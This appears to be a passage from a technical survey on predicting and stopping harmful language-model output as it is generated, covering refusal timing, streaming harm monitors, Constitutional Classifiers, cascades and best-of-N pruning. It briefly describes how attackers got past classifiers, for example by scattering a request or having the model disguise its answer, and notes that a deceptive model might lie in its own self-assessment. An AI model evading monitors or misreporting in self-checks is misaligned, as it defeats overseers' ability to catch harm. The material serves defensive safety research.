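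Rollouts are less informative about rare outcomes. If 1% of completions from a prefix are harmful, sixteen rollouts will all be harmless 85% of the time. If all sixteen have the same outcome, the developer can be 95% confident only that its probability is above 0.83. A hundred rollouts with the same outcome would raise that bound to 0.97.

### Checking for predictable drift

Temporal consistency means that nobody should be able to predict which way a correct forecast will move. To check this, a developer can group test prefixes by their current score and average the change in score over the next 50 tokens. The average should be close to zero in every group. The same check is worth running with prefixes grouped by topic and by opening word.

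A detector that waits for visible harm will fail because its forecast drifts upwards on average. Suppose it gives 0.05 to a harmless opening, but half of the answers that start this way become harmful. If it later gives 1 to the harmful answers and 0 to the others, the average later score is 0.5, which is 0.45 above the first forecast.

The test texts have to be an ordinary sample from the base model. If the developer tests only on harmful texts, even a perfect forecast of harm rises on average as the text goes on, because the developer has selected the texts by how they end.

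If a predictor's forecasts are correct, the squared changes at each token, summed over a text up to the final verdict, average V₀(1 − V₀), where V₀ is the forecast before the first token. For the toy model, this is 0.114. A much larger total means that the predictor overreacts to individual tokens. Maystre and colleagues measured the KL divergence between successive forecasts and found that training for temporal consistency reduced it, though smoother forecasts are not necessarily better.

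### Correcting for rebalanced training data

Rebalancing the training data changes the odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor at every prefix, so the developer can reverse it:

corrected odds = learned odds × (real odds of the attribute / its odds in training)

Suppose a predictor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers gives a score of 0.5, but only 1% of real answers are harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 1. Multiplying by the real odds (1/99) and dividing by the training odds (1) gives corrected odds of 1/99, or a probability of 0.01. With the same correction, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.083, and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.5.

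The correction preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change the ROC AUC. It does change the Brier score, log loss and calibration, so it has to come before those measurements. The test data must also have the real proportions, or weights that restore them.

A single correction is not enough if the developer balanced the data within each prompt. Maystre and colleagues kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem. If the model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, a learned score of 0.5 should become 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. Balanced pairs work well for training a predictor to rank solutions to the same problem, but they remove information about how hard each problem is.

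### When answers settle during reasoning

The limit falls as outcomes settle, that is, as the prefix value gets close to 0 or 1 and stays there. Most evidence about when this happens comes from models that write out a chain of reasoning before answering. Some researchers estimate the prefix value by resampling the rest of the text from many points. Others interrupt the reasoning and force the model to answer at once, which takes less computation but measures something other than the prefix value.

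Suppose a model always multiplies 37 by 41 correctly on the last line of its reasoning. Its chance of a correct final answer is 1 from the beginning, but an answer forced before that line will probably be wrong. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) make this objection to forced answers in *Thought Anchors*. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes whether the forced answer is correct now from whether it stays correct at every later check.

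Bigelow and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They drew 30 continuations for every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, which took about a million tokens per answer. They then used a statistical model to detect abrupt changes in the distribution of outcomes. They found at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 27% to 43% of answers in mathematics and question answering, 7% of stories and none of the answers about coin flips. Most of the answers without an abrupt change kept the same likely outcome throughout. Many changes came in the middle of the mathematics answers, and many came near the end of answers to MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

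Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing an answer without picking any token that would have greatly changed the outcome. The average was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. These figures may overstate how fragile ordinary answers are, because the researchers weighted each continuation by its own probability. A few of the 30 continuations can therefore dominate the result, and the noise can look like the effect of a token that changes the outcome.

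Bogdan and colleagues ran 100 plain rollouts at every sentence, using DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Forced answers changed most after sentences that carried out calculations, while resampled answers depended more on sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt. A predictor of the final outcome should therefore react when the model chooses a method, before the calculation that follows. The study left out problems that the model solved more than 75% of the time, so it can't show how early the outcome is settled on easier ones.

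*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) applied resampling to four newer models, with up to 31 or 32 billion parameters, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. It sampled sixteen rollouts at each of up to 128 line breaks per solution to estimate the chance of a correct answer from that point. In one example, the estimate jumps by at least 0.25 eight times, and then every rollout is correct for a long stretch.

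Some of those jumps may be noise. If the true value stayed at 0.5, two neighbouring estimates from sixteen rollouts would still differ by 0.25 or more about one time in five. The long unanimous stretch is more convincing, because so many correct rollouts in a row would be unlikely by chance.

The paper also tested ways of finding the jumps without rollouts. Changes in the model's forced answer, or related measurements from its activations, worked best for all four models on both sets of questions. Uncertainty about the next token did no better than choosing line breaks blindly. A model may be uncertain between two phrasings that lead to the same answer, or write a wrong step with confidence.

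*Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) reports a more favourable result for next-token uncertainty. It resampled mathematics solutions sixteen times from points where the uncertainty had just risen sharply, and from points where the change was smallest or most negative. Resampling after sharp rises led to more varied conclusions. The two findings are compatible, since this experiment compared extremes in the change in uncertainty, while the other ranked all the line breaks in a solution by average uncertainty.

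In open-ended text, a single word can determine an attribute. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) sampled 20 continuations at each position of "The nurse and his boyfriend tied the knot" and tracked attributes such as the nurse's gender. Once "his" appears, the nurse is a man however the sentence continues.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) interrupted three models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer, using four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems. Confidence in the answer usually jumped at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens for a Gemma 4 model, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers left out cases where the model answered correctly without reasoning,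 so easy questions alone don't explain the early settling.

They conclude that the later reasoning has little or no influence on the answer. Their follow-up test suggests this conclusion is too strong. When they changed half the numbers in the later reasoning of gpt-oss-20b, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The later text can evidently affect the answer if it contains errors, even if it seldom does when the model writes it normally.

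*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B settled on an answer even earlier. Its forced answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But these queries included multiple-choice questions and choosing a software tool, tasks for which a model often has a good answer before it starts reasoning. The model also often changed its answer briefly, about three times per multiple-choice or numeric question, so one forced answer is an unreliable sign that the outcome has settled.

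*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found the opposite pattern on GSM8K. When Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters eventually solved a problem, they could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time. This is unsurprising for problems that need several calculations. The outcome may still have been predictable at that point, because a model that nearly always solves a problem has a high prefix value before its first step.

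### When refusals settle

Whether a reply will be a refusal can be settled much earlier. *ShallowDefend* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that safety training changes a model's output mainly in the first few tokens. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) explains that people tend to put a refusal at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too, and that later tokens follow from the opening.

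*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sampled ten responses per prompt from Llama 3.1 8B on questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity whose answers could help someone cause harm. The token "I" opened the large majority of refusals and almost none of the compliant responses, which most often began with "The" or "To". For a model like this, a predictor that recognizes refusals after one token has achieved very little. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) describes a simple baseline that predicts refusal before the model writes anything, by adding up the probabilities the model gives to typical refusal openings.

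In reasoning models, whether the reply will be a refusal can be settled later, during the reasoning. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four models 1,946 prompts, sampled five chains of reasoning for each prompt, and then sampled five replies from each chain. Replies to the same prompt varied much less once the reasoning was fixed. For gpt-oss-20b, the typical spread of compliance scores among replies from the same chain was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

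They then resampled ten completions after each sentence, for 32 prompts per model on which different chains had led to different outcomes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B often settled on an outcome after its first sentence, while gpt-oss-20b did so gradually. The wording of that first sentence strongly affected the outcome. The average compliance score was 0.98 over fifteen rollouts when the opening was "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", but 0 when it was "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft". A predictor that recognizes only the topic would give both openings the same score.

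Training can also change where in its output a model decides whether to answer. *ShallowDefend* trained a model to assess the request before making that decision. The difference between the models with and without this training was spread over the assessment and peaked near the token that announced the decision. A developer therefore has to measure the decision point again after changing the model's safety training.

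*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in some reasoning models that often complied with harmful requests, a probe's refusal score stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped in the last few tokens before the reply. The paper interprets this as the model recognizing the harm but failing to refuse. For forecasting, a simpler interpretation is that the probe was responding to the harmful request and overestimating the chance of a refusal. The drift check would have exposed this, because the score fell at a predictable point.

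### Failures that good averages hide

A predictor can do well without reading the response, as the version before HaloGuard 2.0 showed. Suppose half the prompts lead to harm 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A predictor that gives a high score to every response to the first kind of prompt, and a low score to every response to the second, has a ROC AUC of 0.90 at every length of partial response.

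The control is a prompt-only baseline, the predictor's result with zero tokens of output. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested a probe that predicts whether a reasoning model's reply to a harmful request will be safe. The probe's F1 rose from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Random guessing at the rate of safe replies in the training data scored 27 in a related test, so the prompt alone accounts for much of the probe's success. A stricter control, like the paired test for HaloGuard, compares only responses to the same prompt. Under that control, the ROC AUC in the imaginary example would fall to 0.5.

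Chan and colleagues also found that the probe did better than classifiers that read the reasoning as text. On one set of requests, its F1 was 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. They take this as evidence that activations contain more information about the coming reply than the text does. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while GPT-4.1-nano had only instructions. The text classifier they did train was much smaller than the reasoning model. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a second probe trained on another large model that reads the same text, as Wei and colleagues did for *ADTGuard*.

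A test can also mislead if its prefixes come from a different model than the one the predictor will monitor. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiment, one opening about identity theft had an average compliance score of 0.18 when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B continued it and 0.58 when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did, so a single predicted score would be wrong for at least one of them, even though both were distilled from the same larger model. Text from elsewhere may also affect a model differently from its own text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting outside text into a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects on its decisions compared with resampling. The control is to sample both the test prefixes and the rollouts from the model that the predictor will monitor, and to report results for each model separately.

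A test can also be too easy because of where the harm appears, as in the timing benchmark that Kavumba and colleagues used, where 91% of the responses turn harmful in the first sentence. To control for this, researchers can report results by where the harm begins and score the text before the harmful sentence separately. The same test should include harmless responses with similar openings.

Only about 73 of the benchmark's 813 responses turn harmful after the first sentence. If a detector caught 90% of those on time, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points. That is too large to separate detectors of similar quality, but these responses would still reveal a detector that does well only when the harm starts in the first sentence.

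## Stopping harmful output while it is being written

A monitor that runs while a model writes needs a rule for turning its scores into actions, and it often applies that rule hundreds of times in one answer. If the rule is poor, the monitor can work badly even with a good predictor.

### How the running system works

The base model writes a token, the predictor scores the new prefix, and the rule determines the action. Wang and colleagues define the simplest version, in which the model continues as long as each token looks safe and the system blocks the rest of the answer at the first that looks unsafe. Some systems can also escalate by sending the exchange to a slower, more accurate detector before deciding. In *C-SafeGen* (2026), a safety classifier checks the text whenever the model completes a claim, and if it finds a problem, the program can go back and sample a different continuation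 instead of stopping.

The designer also has to decide when the user sees each token. Wei and colleagues check every token before releasing it. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences, on the grounds that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable decision. It holds text in a small buffer while the model keeps writing, and releases only the text that has passed the check. If the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds and a sentence has 25 tokens, the first words appear at least half a second late.

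A mistake in how the system stops output can let harmful text through even after a classifier has detected it. When outsiders attacked an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, one of them seemed to have defeated it completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier had flagged the harmful text, but a programming error had let up to 128 more tokens through.

Stopping an answer too late or by mistake can't be undone. A user can copy harmful text as soon as it appears, so deleting it from the screen a few seconds later achieves little. A mistaken stop leaves the user with an incomplete answer, and the detector can't lower its score later because there is no further text to score. The stop also hides how the answer would have ended, so to measure false alarms, a developer has to generate the missing endings separately or run the detector for a while without letting it stop anything.

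### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose a detector wrongly flags each token of a harmless answer with probability 0.01%, independently of the other tokens. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A detector that is right on 9,999 of every 10,000 tokens would wrongly stop nearly one long answer in ten. Its error rate would have to fall to about one token in a million for it to wrongly stop only one long answer in a thousand.

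In practice, errors are correlated, because neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, the same 0.01% rate affects only about 0.5% of answers. That rate could affect anywhere from 0.01% of answers, if every token of an affected answer sets off an alarm, to 10%, if no answer has more than one alarm. Per-token accuracy is therefore of little use for predicting how many answers a monitor will interrupt.

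Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, give a practical example. They trained classifiers on finished responses, then ran them on every prefix. They also built the Streaming Content Monitor, a detector with token-level training. The table gives the percentage of harmless responses that each one flagged:

| Model size (parameters) | Classifier on finished responses | Same kind of classifier on every prefix | Streaming Content Monitor |
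|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.2 | 12.4 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| 7 billion | 6.7 | 36.8 | 2.3 |

The increase comes partly from repetition and partly from these classifiers having been trained only on finished text. But it is large, even though Li and colleagues tuned how many flagged tokens trigger an alarm.

A perfect predictor of the prefix value would cause few false alarms, however often the system checked the score. Suppose 1% of answers become harmful, every answer starts with a score of 0.01, and the system stops an answer when its score reaches 0.9. Temporal consistency keeps the average score at 0.01, counting each stopped answer at the score it had when it was stopped. If the system stops a share s of the answers, they contribute at least 0.9s to that average, so s is at most 0.01/0.9, or 1.1%. At least 90% of the stopped answers would have become harmful,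 so false alarms affect at most 0.11% of all answers. A real predictor makes errors, and each new token is another chance for an error to push the score over the threshold.

### Ways to reduce false alarms

One way to reduce false alarms is to stop the output only after two flags in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues did in testing StreamGuard. If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of being falsely flagged, this cuts the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 tokens from 9.5% to 0.001%. It helps much less when errors persist. At the same error rate per token, if a false flag has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of a false alarm falls only from about 1% to 0.9%.

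Li and colleagues instead stop an answer once it contains k flagged tokens, which need not be adjacent. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. They suggest a small k for children's services and a larger one for customer support. However, a count that never resets makes a long harmless answer more likely to be stopped by mistake. If k = 3 and each token independently has a 0.1% chance of being falsely flagged, a harmless answer has an 8% chance of being stopped within 1,000 tokens and an 88% chance within 5,000.

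The smoothing that Cunningham and colleagues use works best when errors are independent. Averaging 16 errors reduces their typical size to 25% if they are independent, but only to 73% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Smoothing also can't prevent a false alarm if the score stays high throughout a harmless discussion of a dangerous subject.

The most dependable remedy is to set the threshold using whole conversations. The developer runs the complete rule, including any smoothing, on n harmless conversations and records the highest score in each. If the threshold is the k-th largest of these scores, a new harmless conversation from the same source will exceed it with probability at most k/(n + 1). With 9,999 conversations and k = 10, that is 0.1%. The guarantee holds however long the conversations are and however strongly the scores within each one are correlated, because each conversation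 counts as one observation. The probability is an average over possible calibration samples, and the guarantee no longer applies if users start asking about different things.

No comparable guarantee covers missed attacks, because attackers change their methods in response to the detector. *C-SafeGen* aims for "certified" safe generation by searching for the most probable text that its safety classifier accepts. Harmful text that the classifier misses would also meet that condition.

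### Stopping now or waiting for more text

A simple cost rule makes the choice explicit. Let p be the probability that the answer will become harmful, F the cost of stopping a harmless answer, and H the harm that the rest of a harmful answer would do. If the system has only one chance to decide, stopping costs (1 − p)F on average and continuing costs pH. Stopping is better when

p > F/(F + H)

If the harm is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.01. That would block a great many harmless answers.

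Usually the system can wait and check again. Split H into D, the harm done by text the user sees before the next check, and R, the harm in the rest. Suppose the next check stops a harmful answer with probability r and a harmless one with probability f. Waiting then costs

p[D + (1 − r)R] + (1 − p)fF

and stopping now is better when

p/(1 − p) > (1 − f)F / [D + (1 − r)R]

Here are some examples with F = 1 and H = 99:

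| Situation | D | R | r | f | Stop now if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Perfect next check | 1 | 98 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Good but imperfect next check | 1 | 98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Same check, text held in a buffer | 0 | 99 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| All the harm comes at once, as with a private phone number | 99 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Waiting for the next check is a good choice for long instructions if that check is reliable, but even a 5% chance that it misses the harm lowers the threshold for stopping from 0.50 to 0.14. A buffer raises the threshold only slightly in this example, because most of the expected harm comes from answers that the next check would miss.

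The rule takes only the next check into account, and it works only if the score is a real probability. It also requires a measure of how bad each kind of mistake is, which nobody knows with much precision. Developers therefore usually choose an acceptable false alarm rate and block as many attacks as they can within it. Sharma and colleagues, for example, tried combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within their limits. One limit was at most 0.5% extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

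### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained their monitor on FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and responses. The responses came from an existing safety dataset and from a model without safety training. Three moderation tools voted on whether the new responses were harmful. A language model then labelled each sentence, and the researchers dropped responses whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label. Within each harmful sentence, they marked the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful.

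This is a crude way to find harmful words. Unlike a boundary label, the label it produces returns to 0 at the next harmless word. The researchers chose it after two other methods gave poor results. They later found that the monitor's stops depended mainly on nouns and verbs and took this as a sign that the labels had worked, but a monitor trained on these labels could hardly have learned anything else.

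The monitor has one output that scores each token and another that scores the finished response. Only the token scorer remains after training. A third term in the loss connects the two. If h is the score for the whole response and m the highest token score, the penalty is

−log(1 − h + hm)

When h is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 if m is 0.2 and 0.09 if m is 0.9. The monitor therefore learns to flag at least one token in a response it scores as harmful. Li and colleagues also want harmless responses to have no flagged tokens, but the term barely enforces this, because the penalty is only 0.01 when h is 0.1 and m is 0.9. Consistent with this, adding the term to the 7-billion-parameter version raised recall on harmful responses from 92.4% to 97.2% and lowered precision from 99.0% to 97.1%.

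The 7-billion-parameter monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. Its F1, averaged over the harmful and harmless classes, was 97.5, compared with 92.8 for a classifier of the same size that read finished responses. That classifier seems to have been unusually weak, because one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 98.2. It is therefore more accurate to say that the monitor nearly matches classifiers that read finished responses than that it beats them.

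The 18% figure applies only to harmful responses, since the monitor has to read a harmless one to the end. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words, so 18% of a typical one is about 75 words. The paper does not report the distance from the first harmful word to the stop, so it is unclear how much of that text was already harmful.

FineHarm is also an easy test in one respect, because almost 99% of its harmful responses answer harmful prompts, while most of its harmless ones answer harmless prompts. Flagging every response to a harmful prompt, without reading any of them, would give a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 67.5%. The 7-billion-parameter classifier that Li and colleagues ran on every prefix got 98.4% and 67.9%, so it was no more useful than checking the prompt. The monitor did much better, so it must have learned something from the responses.

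### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Sharma and colleagues guarded a model with two classifiers, one that checked the prompt and one that scored the answer at every token. They invited outsiders to try to make a prototype answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found one method that got it to answer all ten in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a real product.

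An improved version, built to block information about chemical weapons, was far more practical. It blocked over 95% of automated attacks, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14%. On 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

These attack results describe complete outputs, so an answer counted as blocked might have been stopped only after the harmful part was written. To check, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 attack attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. When the output classifier had blocked an answer, they cut the answer off at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold, and a language model judged whether the text up to that point was harmful. It was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts.

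That is a good result for the whole system, but the output classifier's own rate of late stops is higher, because the prompt classifier blocked some attempts before the model wrote anything. The paper does not report how many. If the prompt classifier had blocked 9,000 of the 9,670, for instance, then 117 late stops among the other 670 would be a rate of 17%. A further 3.3% of attempts got past both classifiers, so harmful text may have reached the attacker in up to 4.5% of attempts.

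The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from token prices and average lengths, assuming that the output classifier read each answer once, when it was complete, so the figure doesn't measure delay. Most of the added cost came from checking long prompts. The average conversation had 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and both classifiers used the same size of model, so reading the output accounts for about 3% of the added cost, or 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points.

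### The two-stage system of 2026

Further attacks exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer. Some scattered a request through a longer text, and others made the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. It was harder to defeat but took 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers.

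They recovered the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap detector screens everything and a better one checks only what looks suspicious. If the better detector costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

cost of the first stage + share escalated × 1

In the first version, a text classifier screened all traffic and escalated roughly 10% of it to a second classifier that used about three times as much compute. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, this version took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The final version screens with a probe, which uses almost no compute, and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055 units. This is about an eighth as much as the first version, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

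The probe's threshold has to be fairly low, since an attack that the probe misses never reaches the second stage. For escalated exchanges, the system again averages the two detectors' logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, so the probe's logit still counts in the second stage. If the probe's logit is 2, the classifier's has to be below about −2.4 to bring the combined probability under 0.5.

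From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which the system's decisions don't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges were flagged. The table compares four designs. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

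| Design | Added computation, relative to separate classifiers | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

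The saving in computation is clear, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it looks in the paper's summary. The summary compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the paper's measurements, separate classifiers refused 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade before it.

The final system also had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are too small to rank the designs with confidence. At the text cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would have revealed 1.7 weaknesses on average, and one or none about half the time. The bounty programs also differed in their questions and payments. Experts outside the program, using automated tools and much effort, found methods that worked against the text cascade on all the questions.

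Automation has since made such attacks quicker to find. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that an automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human submission on each of eight questions against each of three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The attacker took 24 to 48 hours, while the human competitions had taken weeks to months. Hours of failed human attacks are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they were in 2025.

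A detector can stop harmful output only while it is running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not cover the contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026.

### What a strict threshold costs

For Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic chose a wider "safety margin" than before, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. At launch, Anthropic sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead. It expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. This is the cost rule with a very large H, though the classifier judged the request rather than a partial answer.

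*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, the score was 55.56%, so the weaker model correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after a refusal. Mistakenly passing a question to another model is clearly much less harmful than mistakenly refusing it, which makes a low threshold easier to justify.

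### Judging the answer after it is finished

A detector that waits for the whole answer has the full context and needs only one check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. Following a short added instruction, Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused. The assessment takes little extra computation because the model's calculations for the conversation are still in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), puts the added computation at under 2%.

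With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. Those percentages measure agreement with that classifier, so they don't account for harm that both the method and the classifier missed. A model that had learned to deceive its users might also lie in its own assessment.

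A false positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, but workable for adding up flags across many conversations. An account with 100 harmless conversations a day would get one false flag a day on average, and five or more on about 0.3% of days if the errors were independent. An account that misused the model in half of its 100 conversations would get about 39 flags. Security researchers and others with sensitive but legitimate work would get more false flags than calculated here, so a person still has to review the cases. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every day, and one investigation uncovered more than 100,000 violations by a single customer.

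Pooling can also reveal harm that no single answer contains. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service for finding misuse spread across many requests while the conversation data stay in the customer's cloud. A monitor that scores one answer at a time could miss this misuse even if it judged every prefix correctly.

Delayed action also denies attackers immediate feedback. 凤凰网 reports that when Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live block, attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 79%. The site says this was because attackers could see which message had triggered the block and rephrase it. Stopping in the middle of an answer reveals even more, since it shows roughly which words caused the stop. Live blocking can still work, though, because the attackers in Cunningham and colleagues' tests could also see when the system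 blocked them, and they found only one serious weakness.

The main objection to checking an answer only after it is finished is that the user already has the text. Li and colleagues point out that a provider can avoid this only by withholding the whole answer until it has been checked, which makes the user wait. At 20 milliseconds per token, a 600-token answer would appear after 12 seconds. How much a late check matters depends on the harm. Closing a fraudster's account after one day can prevent most of a campaign that needs thousands of messages, but one complete set of weapon instructions may be enough for an attacker. Anthropic therefore included both real-time classifiers and offline monitoring in its 2025 safeguards plan for more dangerous models.

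## Dropping unpromising answers early

When a model writes many answers to one question and the user sees only the best, ending weak answers early saves tokens. Stopping an answer by mistake matters less in this setting, because it does harm only if the discarded answer would have been better than the one the user gets.

### Best-of-N sampling

In *best-of-N* sampling, a model writes N answers to a question, a *verifier* scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) created GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to test this method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the team labelled each by whether it reached the right number. A second model learned to predict those labels and then ranked 100 new solutions to each test problem. This improved performance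 about as much as making the original model 30 times bigger.

"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) describes a verifier that estimates the chance of a correct answer after every token, so it was already a prefix predictor. The researchers trained it this way because it judged finished solutions better than a verifier trained only on the last token. They still generated all 100 solutions to each problem in full before choosing one.

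In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose with up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to turn up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this as a competition between the highest scores of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for incorrect ones. About 16% of each kind score above 2, but an incorrect answer is some 200 times as likely to score above 5. With enough answers, the highest-scoring one will almost always be wrong. Dropping answers early frees compute to generate more of them, which can bring a system closer to that point.

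### What an early cut saves and what it loses

Suppose a system starts N answers, keeps K of them after c tokens, and finishes those at length L. It writes

KL + (N − K)c tokens

If a system starts 16 answers, keeps the best 8 after 10 tokens and finishes those at 150 tokens each, it generates 8 × 150 + 8 × 10 = 1,280 tokens. Finishing all 16 would take 2,400 tokens, and writing only 8 from the start would take 1,200. Choosing among twice as many openings therefore takes only 80 extra tokens.

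Dropping answers early risks losing a good one that starts slowly. In one GSM8K-style problem, Evan has $1, a friend gives him $12, and the task is to find how much more he needs for a $20 watch. A solution that opens with "12 + 1 = 13" has completed a correct step within ten tokens. One that opens with "Let's first list what each person has" may be just as likely to end correctly, but it gives the predictor little evidence of that, so the predictor may rank it low enough to drop it.

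Cutting later gives the predictor more text but saves less computation. The table assumes that only one of the 16 answers is correct and that the scores of correct and incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. The ROC AUC values are illustrative, though 0.7 is realistic for a cut at about ten tokens.

| Cut-off | ROC AUC at the cut-off | Tokens written | Chance of losing the only correct answer |
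|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens (random choice) | 0.5 | 1,200 | 50% |
| 10 tokens | 0.7 | 1,280 | 24% |
| 40 tokens | 0.8 | 1,520 | 13% |
| 90 tokens | 0.9 | 1,920 | 4% |
| No cut | – | 2,400 | 0% |

These losses fall mainly on hard problems. If four of the 16 answers were correct, even a random cut would discard all four less than 4% of the time. Some losses are unavoidable because the outcome is still open at the cut-off. If a system drops openings with a prefix value of 0.3, about 30% of them would have led to correct answers, however good its predictor is.

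### Evidence from short answers

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that starts far more answers than the graphics processor has memory to finish, which is possible because short prefixes take up little memory. Whenever memory is about to run out, a reward model scores the partial answers and the system drops a fixed fraction of them, such as the lower-scoring half.

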